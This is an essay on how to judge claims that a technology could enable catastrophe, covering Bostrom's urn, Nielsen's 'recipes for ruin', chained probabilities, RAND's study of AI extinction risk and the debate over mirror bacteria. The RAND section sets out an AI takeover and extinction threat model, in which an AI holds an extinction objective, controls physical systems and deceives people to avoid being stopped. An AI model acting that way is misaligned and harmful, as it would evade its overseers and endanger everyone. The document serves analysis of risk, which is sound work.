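# Could a technology enable catastrophe? How to judge the arguments for yes, for no and for withholding judgement

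## The question and the answers people give

Debates about catastrophic technology are about whether some invention, existing or future, could make possible a disaster that nobody could have caused before. Some of these debates concern a particular device or experiment. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Physicists later examined whether a particle accelerator could turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter, and biologists have warned that bacteria made of mirror-image molecules might spread unchecked through the biosphere. Other debates concern technology in general, including inventions nobody has thought of yet. Some people are sure the answer is yes, and others are sure it is no. Others have looked at the evidence and think it supports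 neither answer, and some would rather not discuss the matter.

Catastrophe means harm on the scale of hundreds of millions of deaths or the collapse of civilisation. An existential catastrophe also involves extinction or permanent ruin. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes a spectrum from the catastrophic to the existential, since a disaster that kills a billion people may lead to wars and infrastructure failures that kill the rest. A technology enables a catastrophe if it makes one possible for an actor or accident that could not have caused it before. A method that let a private person make a nuclear warhead at home would meet this definition. A more accurate missile would not if it went to a state that already had thousands of warheads, though it may make nuclear war more likely.

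### Four senses of "could"

"Could" is the word that causes most of the trouble, because people use it for at least four different claims.

The weakest is that the laws of physics allow the harm. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether any arrangement of a thousand protons, neutrons and electrons would destroy the world if it came into being. Another question concerns Ice-9, a form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and freezes any liquid water it touches, and so freezes the oceans. Whether such a form of water can exist depends on the laws of physics, not on anyone's skill or budget.

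A stronger claim is that someone can build the technology. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković borrows a definition of "exploratory engineering" that separates the two claims: it is the art of working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and which of those human scientists could plausibly reach. Many techniques may be physically possible but out of reach. Nielsen thinks our present understanding is probably so far from complete that a world-destroying method might exist and stay unknown for the foreseeable future.

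Another claim is that the technology is within a given actor's reach. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no group other than a state has ever had them. After the weapons designer Ted Taylor remarked in print on how simple a bomb could be, at least two people produced plausible designs for a homemade one. The main obstacle, by Nielsen's account, was getting fissile material rather than knowing how to design a bomb. France could therefore destroy a city with an atomic bomb, but a hobbyist with a good design and no fissile material could not.

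The most demanding claim is that the technology would do catastrophic harm despite the defences already in place. Nielsen at first thought that the existence of such technologies depended only on physics and on how advanced a civilisation was. He explains in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he gave up this view because whether a given molecule starts a pandemic depends partly on how well the immune systems of the day can make antibodies against it. In *Which Future?* (2026), he notes that as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, to show how much of the protection against fire comes from building materials, detectors, codes and fire brigades. In this sense of "could", the right answer may change from one decade to the next as defences change, even though the physics stays the same.

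A disaster that physics firmly rules out needs no further argument, but showing that physics allows one settles very little, because people may still be unable to cause it. Two people may therefore agree on every fact and still give different answers, one insisting that no law of physics forbids the disaster and the other that no terrorist could cause it.

### One technology, or any technology

A claim about one specific technology also differs from the general claim that some catastrophic technology, perhaps one nobody has imagined, remains to be discovered. Nielsen lists specific candidates (an engineered virus, mirror bacteria, easily made nuclear weapons) and calls the search for them an unpleasant parlour game. The general question is about which technologies are physically possible and which of them people will discover.

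One established case would show that the answer to the general question is yes, but refuting even twenty cases would not show that it is no, because the list of possible technologies has no known end. Physicists can calculate whether a particular reaction will spread, and biologists can study a particular organism, but nobody can test all future technology. Nielsen grants that the general claim is not testable in the usual sense, but he thinks people can still judge how plausible it is from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons, none of which was easy to foresee.

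### Bostrom's urn

The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces an early version of the general question to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima. Most people now discuss the question in the form Bostrom's paper gave it.

Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things.

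To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom changes one fact of nuclear history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions. A bomb based on Szilard's idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment supposes that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. It is persuasive mostly because it follows what Szilard could have done next. Few of his colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, some of the physicists who had lost their field would guess the reason. Employees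 would leak the secret, and scientists abroad would find the method for themselves. Once cities were being destroyed, governments could try to confiscate glass and batteries, and could enforce the ban with informers, raids and executions on the spot. Bostrom calls that the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

In this scenario, civilisation could be destroyed without any one person having the power to do it alone, or any coordination, if very many people could each destroy a city and a tiny fraction of them wanted to. If the fraction were one in ten million (an illustration; Bostrom gives no figure), a world of eight billion people would contain 800 such people. Greater destructiveness can also make up for a weapon being harder to make, and the reverse. If a small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to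 make, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. He means that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (1.2 billion of the eight billion people now alive), a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade, or something as bad. Bostrom defines a separate version for existential catastrophe but mostly leaves it aside, because he thinks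 a lesser disaster would already justify drastic measures.

The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present state of the world, and it has three parts:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
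- **Limited global governance.** No dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where states see their vital security at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's hypothesis is much stronger than the claim that some technology could enable a catastrophe. It requires devastation to be "extremely likely", so someone who puts the risk from future inventions at one in ten rejects it, but still has good reason to worry. Its last clause allows that better policing and governance could prevent the devastation, so it does not predict doom. The hypothesis also covers more than "easy nukes". Bostrom counts a world as vulnerable if technology gives powerful states strong reasons to strike first,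 if a great many slightly damaging acts add up to devastation (he imagines a much worse version of global warming), or if a respectable experiment has a hidden danger that destroys everyone.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but given the available evidence, it seems to him unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom says in a note that the urn metaphor has important limitations. If the balls are fixed in number and colour and the drawing never stops, we will eventually draw any black ball in the urn. Real invention differs from this in several ways. Ćirković objects that researchers do not draw blindly, because technologies grow out of neighbouring technologies, so people could map the possibilities and avoid the dangerous ones. In *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*, an online discussion of the working paper, one reader proposed that some white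 balls lighten the colour of the balls still in the urn, as a century of medical advances has lowered the risk of a man-made pandemic. Nielsen argues that the number of possible designs grows so fast that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long people search. These points don't show that the urn holds no black ball, but they do mean that we might never draw one that is there.

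### Friendly worlds and recipes for ruin

Nielsen named the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. In his rough formulation, humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He decided against defining it as the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, because that would include everyone who falls short of Bostrom's "extremely likely", even people who think disaster is about as probable as not, and a world with those odds is not friendly. Nielsen prefers two distinct positions with a continuum between them. The two formulations also set different thresholds. Bostrom's is devastation and Nielsen's is the extinction of civilisation, so an invention that all but guaranteed the death of a fifth of humanity would satisfy Bostrom's hypothesis without refuting Nielsen's.

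Nielsen's other term is "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily followed method of causing catastrophe. One of the questions for his oracle is whether there is a simple recipe with which a bright teenager, given $10,000 and a month, could build a device that destroys the world without arousing suspicion. He stresses that this isn't directly about AI, which enters only later, as something that might find the recipe. His threshold for ruin varies. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023), he describes technologies that are trivial to make and threaten civilisation, while in the 2025 talk he mentions the end of humanity or the death of more than 90 per cent of people. In that talk he also treats the existence of such a recipe as if it were the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, but the hypothesis is broader. A recipe for ruin matches the "easy nukes" kind of vulnerability, and Bostrom's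 hypothesis could be true even in a world where only great powers could do the damage.

Nielsen uses an invented planet to show how a civilisation might overlook a recipe for catastrophe. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains thinly coated with oxide. Fire is unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a little pure oxygen and a strong spark might ignite the sands, and the fire would keep burning on the carbon dioxide in the air. The danger would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they had learnt a lot of chemistry, and by then almost anyone could start the fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Even if the chemistry holds up, the example shows that a civilisation could be unaware of such a recipe, but doesn't show whether ours is.

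### The camps

Nielsen expected people to split into two camps, those who instinctively feel that recipes for ruin are possible and those who instinctively feel that they are not. He also found a third camp, people who really do not want to engage with the question. He writes that they in effect choose the incumbent position, that the world is friendly, without arguing for it. He does not say how many people are in each camp. He leans towards yes himself, but claims only that such technologies "may be discovered". In *Brief remarks*, he writes that someone who is sure the answer is no may think existing systems of governance sufficient, while someone who says yes has to ask what should replace or strengthen them.

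His list leaves out people who have gone through the arguments and concluded that the evidence supports neither yes nor no. Their position is easily mistaken for a refusal to engage, because people who refuse to engage don't give an answer either. But someone who is withholding judgement can, if asked, name the arguments they examined, say where each falls short, and say what would change their mind. Bostrom comes close to this position, but he warns against confidence in no without also warning against confidence in yes. Working out whether and when withholding judgement is justified requires a separate theory.

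More recently Nielsen has come to think it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true or false. The answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, in his judgement, bioengineering has put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. The claim about smaller actors is the contentious one. Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more damage and said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or any of the other usual examples.

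The reframing builds on Bostrom's point that one invention can open a vulnerability and another can close it, and it usefully makes institutions part of the answer. People still have to judge particular technologies, because how vulnerable the world is in a given year depends on what those technologies could do, who could use them and what defences they would face.

Anyone judging such a claim should first state it precisely, including what "could" means in it. They then have to test the argument for yes and the arguments for no, which may be calculations that rule out the harm, or assurances that nobody can build the technology or that defences would contain it. They also need to know what experiments can settle and how far to trust track records and experts. If the evidence still favours neither side, they must decide whether to withhold judgement, find out which answer everyone is assuming,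 and work out how to act while the question is open.

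## Stating the claim so that it can be judged

A worry such as "bioengineering could end civilisation" is too vague to check. Nielsen's questions to his imaginary oracle are a good way to make it precise, because whoever asks them has to say who acts, with how much money and in how much time. The most useful question has a number as its answer: what is the least it would cost a bright teenager, with a month's work and an easy recipe, to build a device that destroys the world?

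Asking whether $10,000 would be enough sets an arbitrary cut-off, since the answer might be no at $10,000 and yes at $20,000. Asking for the lowest cost avoids this and shows how far apart two people's estimates are. Hundreds of millions of people could pay $10,000, while only governments and the largest companies could pay $10 billion. Someone who thinks no sum would be enough can say so, and the argument is then about physics and engineering.

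The oracle also separates the question of whether such a method exists from the question of whether anyone could find it, which people tend to confuse. Nielsen noticed that arguments about AI often begin with somebody claiming that a future system will have godlike powers, and a sceptic reasonably answering that it won't. Asking first whether a recipe for ruin exists postpones that dispute. Nielsen fears that a near-future superintelligence would find one, though he offers this only as an intuition.

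An exact question may still have no agreed answer. Nielsen once asked on Twitter what would happen if someone aimed a single electron with an energy of 10^60 electronvolts at the Earth. Even the people who knew the relevant physics disagreed, though it was clear what they disagreed about. One reason they disagreed is that a good answer may require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has.

### The chain of conditions

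Nielsen writes that people who want to feel safe from recipes for ruin have to hope that no such recipe exists, that superintelligent AI cannot develop it, that the AI's safeguards stop people from learning it, or that nobody who learns it is willing and able to use it. A catastrophe therefore requires that the method exists, someone finds it, the safeguards fail and someone uses it. The same conditions apply without AI, for instance if a physicist finds the method and the safeguard is secrecy. It helps to add a fifth condition, that the defences available at the time fail to contain the harm.

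A chain shows which part of a claim an objection attacks. In his 2025 talk, Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, passes between people who have no symptoms, and evades vaccines. One sceptic doubts that such a virus can exist. Nielsen answers that viruses with each of these properties are known, and that researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the vaccinated mice. These examples make a lethal, vaccine-evading virus more plausible, but don't show that a single virus that infects people could have all four properties. Another sceptic doubts that anyone wants the world to end. Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. By one historian's account, police found enough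 of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed dozens. Aum is good evidence that some people want to end the world, but it also shows that such people may fail even with money and training.

Other claims sound alarming because they leave out a necessary step. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz write that a gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life on Earth. Obtaining the gallon would be easier than distributing it, which would mean getting a lethal dose to each of eight billion people. Nobody has described a way of doing that.

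### Multiplying the links, and looking at only one path

Once people have a chain, they usually want to put a probability on each link and multiply. If there are five links and each is given a probability of 0.5, the product is about 0.03. Multiplying like this is correct only if the links are independent, meaning that learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of the others.

Suppose that in half of possible worlds dangerous methods are plentiful and institutions weak, so that every link has a probability of 0.9, and that in the other half every link has a probability of 0.1. Each link still averages 0.5, so someone who considered the links one at a time would give the same five answers as before. But the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, in the dangerous worlds and almost zero in the safe ones. The average is about 30 per cent, roughly ten times the earlier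 figure.

The remedy is to ask how likely each link is if all the earlier ones hold. In this example, once a single link has held, the odds are already nine to one that the world is a dangerous one, so the later links become much more probable:

| Link | Probability considered alone | Probability if the earlier links hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
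| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Dependence between links can also make a catastrophe less likely than multiplying their probabilities suggests. Nielsen points out that if someone in the late 1930s had published a convincing argument that nuclear bombs would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Finding a danger may make the safeguards against it work. In the extreme case, two links that each have a probability of 0.5 never both hold, so the real chance is zero, not the 25 per cent that multiplication gives.

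The number of links is also partly a matter of taste. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse the argument that AI threatens humanity as having only two premises. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.5 to every uncertain link would get 25 per cent from a two-link version of a claim and 3 per cent from a five-link version, on the same evidence.

Even a correct product gives the probability of only one path to the harm, and other paths can raise the total. If ten independent paths led to the same catastrophe, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 26 per cent. Real paths usually share links, which limits how much the extra ones add. If all ten need a group that wants mass death, and the chance that such a group will exist is 10 per cent, the total cannot exceed 10 per cent. So refuting one scenario refutes the general claim only if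 the same objection defeats the other scenarios too.

### RAND's test of extinction by AI

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran this kind of test on one such claim in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who worked on the report, describes the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One such scenario would refute the hypothesis.

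The team counted only the death of the whole species, not societal collapse. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and set aside whether it would try. Defining the harm this specifically was sensible, because people mean very different things by terms like "doom" and "existential risk". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. The meanings vary even within RAND. In its panel discussion *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux worried about a slow decay of the institutions people need to live meaningful lives, Jonathan Welburn about a collapse that might harm several generations without being permanent, and Jeff Alstott about someone bringing back smallpox.

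The team looked at nuclear war first. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The team also found that AI could not at present cause a launch. According to an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), this is because command systems have strict safeguards, and it could change if governments gave AI a part in the chain of decision or if AI broke in. The finding about survivors depends on the size of today's arsenals, not on those safeguards. At the panel discussion where Boudreaux spoke, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, said that a country could apparently build an arsenal capable of causing extinction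 "if it really wanted to", The Debrief reported.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,000, it would have to kill all but one person in a million. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

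On climate, the team concluded that carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much stronger greenhouse gases that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. In the passages The Sociable quotes, the team calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They add that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

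In every scenario the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped;
- the ability to keep running once the people who maintain it are dead.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. In his view, it would be very hard, though not completely impossible, for an AI to cause extinction. This does not confirm the starting hypothesis. The gases are a physical means of extinction, but the team did not establish that an AI could use them, and it did not settle the question about pathogens.

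The team also studied the three methods mainly one at a time, but recognised that a capable attacker might combine them. The team notes that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### What critics and later work have added

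A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Its more interesting objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

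The Rotterdam ratio is a poor guide to how easy this would be, because it leaves out the German army already in the country. A commenter on the reply complained that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of killing everyone. But the reply does show that RAND's list of requirements assumes an AI would have to survive without human maintainers from the start. An AI that ruled over living people could make them run its power stations until it had replaced them. RAND's analysis is therefore more convincing about a sudden attempt to kill everyone than about extinction by AI in general.

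In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the belief that weapon-makers need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. If they are right, making a pathogen is easier than many safety assessments assume, but reaching the isolated survivors, which Vermeer's team saw as the main limitation, would be as hard as before.

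In October 2026, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported that a Lancet study treats both dangers as threats of extinction this century, though of low likelihood. This need not contradict RAND's nuclear verdict, though it may make it look less secure. Vermeer says that some people would "most likely" survive a nuclear war, which allows for a small chance that nobody would.

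Another weakness of RAND's starting hypothesis is that it is about what someone can describe. Nielsen points out that the most direct way to prove such a danger is to describe a detailed route to it, and that publishing a good enough description would create the danger. Also, a route that people can already describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so the most worrying things a superintelligence might do are the hardest to specify. Vagueness is therefore only weak evidence that a danger is imaginary, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real, since someone with no method in mind would be just as vague.

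### A checklist

A claim can be precise without containing a recipe. It should specify:

- the harm, as a number of deaths or a defined kind of collapse, and whether it is permanent;
- the actor, whether a state, a small group, one person, an AI or an accident, and what skills and intentions the claim assumes;
- the cost, including materials and equipment that money alone may not buy;
- the time, meaning both how long the work takes and the date by which it becomes possible;
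- the defences in place, and whether the claim assumes that they stay as they are.

"Engineered diseases could wipe us out" specifies none of these. This invented claim specifies all five: by 2035, ten trained biologists with $1 million could, within a year, make and release a pathogen that would kill 500 million people despite the vaccines, quarantines and screening of that time. A biologist might dispute the budget and an epidemiologist the death toll, and each would know which part the other rejected.

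## Testing the case that a technology could cause catastrophe

Most arguments for yes start with something people have observed, such as a fire, a virus or a murderous cult, and infer that something much worse is possible. The observation is usually sound, so mistakes are more likely to be in the inference, and the possible mistakes depend on the type of argument.

### From what has happened to what could happen

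The simplest way to argue that a technology could cause catastrophe is to take a mechanism that already does damage and imagine it on a larger scale. Nielsen suggests that if the air contained much more oxygen, fire might come close to being a recipe for ruin, because firestorms like those in the bombings of Tokyo and Dresden would be far easier to start. Living things have already changed the whole planet in a comparable way. About 2.4 billion years ago, some cyanobacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that gives off oxygen, which very likely poisoned many other organisms and caused a mass extinction. This kind of argument depends on nothing interrupting the mechanism as it grows. In the 1970s and 1980s, many people expected population growth to end in calamity, but urbanisation, birth control and better food production mostly removed the danger.

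People also argue that because certain traits are each known to exist, a single object could have them all, such as the virus that Nielsen's cultist asks for. To show that extreme lethality is realistic, Nielsen mentions a strain of myxoma virus that kills nearly every European rabbit it infects. But traits can conflict. For example, a virus that kills its host within hours gives the host little time to infect anyone else. Anyone who argues this way has to show that the traits are compatible.

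A more general argument is based on past surprises. Nielsen has found that quite a few imaginative scientists with a long view of technology think recipes for ruin plausible. He thinks this is because they know how unlikely fire, superconductivity and nuclear chain reactions would have seemed before anyone discovered them. Experts have missed such things. Admiral William Leahy, for example, told President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. This history is a good reason not to rule out catastrophe, but it gives little support to the claim that any particular technology could cause one. Most surprises, such as hot-air balloons and gravitational-wave detectors, never threatened civilisation. Some were mistakes, like polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be impure water.

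Nielsen also argues that deep understanding is always "dual use". Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors, much of modern medicine and nuclear weapons, and he thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons. He may be right that the theory can't be limited to good uses, but governments can restrict the materials or equipment that a harmful application often needs and the useful ones don't. They control plutonium, for example, without suppressing quantum mechanics. The argument is therefore a reason to expect catastrophe only where the harmful application can't be separated from the useful ones and the same understanding doesn't help defenders just as much.

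The remaining argument is that some people want to cause destruction. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Nielsen thinks such intentions are more common than people assume, but that the people who have them are often mentally ill and not especially competent. He fears that AI will make them more competent, and laboratory trials have begun to test whether it does so in biology. The existence of such people makes it more likely that someone would use a catastrophic method, but it isn't evidence that such a method exists.

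### Mirror bacteria

The case of mirror bacteria combines most of these arguments, and scientists have examined it in unusual detail. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse them all at once, so such an organism could come only from a laboratory. We therefore can't argue that mirror bacteria must be safe because anything so dangerous would already have arisen naturally.

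In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities for work towards synthetic mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Five years later 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, published a warning in the journal *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They write that most of them were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could pose major risks.

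Their argument about immunity depends on the shape of molecules. Many immune receptors and enzymes fit their targets as a glove fits a hand, so they would fit mirror-image targets badly or not at all. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that the immune system normally inspects, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body destroys them. If the body failed to destroy mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed it. The authors also fear that mirror bacteria could infect an unusually wide range of species, because they might not need the special adaptations that many germs have for infecting a particular host.

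In soil and water, viruses and predators such as amoebae limit the number of ordinary bacteria. The authors expect mirror bacteria to be immune to the viruses and think the bacteria may also resist many predators and most natural antibiotics. Much of the available food would have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and many common bacteria can live on those alone.

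The steps differ a lot in how well they are supported:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Mirror proteins provoke weak immune responses | Experiments on mirror proteins |
| Bacteria often get into the body's tissues | Observations of ordinary bacteria |
| Some bacteria can live on nutrients without handedness | Experiments on ordinary bacteria |
| A whole mirror bacterium would escape many immune defences | Inference from separate molecules |
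| The infections would often kill | Inference from what unchecked bacteria do |
| Viruses and predators would fail to control the bacteria | Inference, strongest for viruses |
| The bacteria would spread through many ecosystems | Inference, partly by comparison with invasive species |

The experiments test parts of the system, but the catastrophe depends on how the whole would behave. So the authors say only that they "cannot rule out" that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They don't give a probability, and IFLScience reported that one of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate.

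The scientists who warn about mirror bacteria also expect the usual defences to fail. Researchers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might undo this, and anyone who wanted to remove the safeguard could do so fairly easily. Two of the scientists conclude in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be made safe but not secure. According to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks, releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm. The main difficulty is scale, because a treatment that works in a hospital would not protect forests and oceans.

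They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that funders refuse to pay for attempts and that governments take steps to stop anyone producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They wanted no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs. This counts against the strong form of the dual-use argument because, if they are right, people can have most of the benefits of mirror biology without its most dangerous product. However, the methods for making mirror molecules would also make mirror bacteria easier to create.

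### What critics have said about mirror bacteria

The most important scientific objection is that mirror bacteria would do badly outside the laboratory. The biochemist Andrew Ellington thinks they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage", according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria might have more trouble finding food, but reply that having fewer predators could make up for it.

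This dispute depends on whether mirror bacteria would reproduce faster than they die. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ordinary bacteria in a lake reproduce at 100 per cent a day and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria are short of food and reproduce at only 40 per cent a day, but few predators can eat them, so they die at only 20 per cent. Their numbers would grow by 20 per cent a day, or about a thousandfold in 38 days. If the shortage of food cut their reproduction to 10 per cent, they would die out. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror organism, because none exists.

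Immunologists have looked more closely at the other half of the argument. In *Mirror Image Biology*, a presentation by a biomedical engineer, Kamat (2025) suggests that immune defences that don't depend on handedness would still work but might be slower. At an immunology meeting in April 2026, Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, named several defences that may still work, though how well is uncertain. She also suggested that the infections might resemble those of people with severe immune deficiencies, who can fall gravely ill despite treatment.

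The evidence on antibodies is weaker than it looks because most of it comes from old studies whose samples may have contained some ordinary amino acids, as Stamper (2026) explained at the same meeting in *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*. This doesn't favour the sceptics, since such contamination would tend to make the immune response look stronger than it was, and most of the studies still found little or no response. Wang (2026), in *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life*, described more encouraging preliminary work in which mice produced antibodies to mirror protein fragments attached to other molecules, especially when the mice were also given a substance that boosts immune responses, but nobody has shown that these antibodies would protect against an infection.

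Other critics object mainly to early restrictions. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist whose laboratory works on mirror-image molecules, accepts that banning dangerous mirror organisms should be uncontroversial. But he warns that pre-emptive protection against distant risks can be a slippery path when so much is unknown. Sven Klussmann, who founded a pharmaceutical company, said that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans (2025) and co-authors doubt whether mirror life is possible at all. They also argue that permanently banning a technology with potential benefits could itself do harm, and want researchers to pause and reassess at agreed points. Zhu and Klussmann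 both work with the molecules that restrictions might affect, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them. Someone could agree with all of these critics and still think that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic.

In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop on the subject. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record one speaker's view that significant evidence for judging the threat is lacking and that views on it vary. Participants wanted to know whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, whether predators could eat them and how quickly immune systems would respond. Some pointed to survivorship bias, the mistake of generalising from survivors alone. Biologists mostly study organisms that established themselves, while the fossil record is full of organisms that did not. Ellington doubted that mirror bacteria could compete but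 suggested that a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine with which a cell makes proteins, might be a red line.

Before the workshop, the two authors in Think Global Health said that the Academies were conducting "an independent scientific investigation", which overstated its independence. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of eleven of the *Science* authors, paid for the workshop, and the National Academies explain that only the participants who expressed the views in such proceedings endorse them. The fund also sponsored the 2026 immunology session. The findings may still be right, but a consensus study by scientists with no stake in the warning would be stronger evidence.

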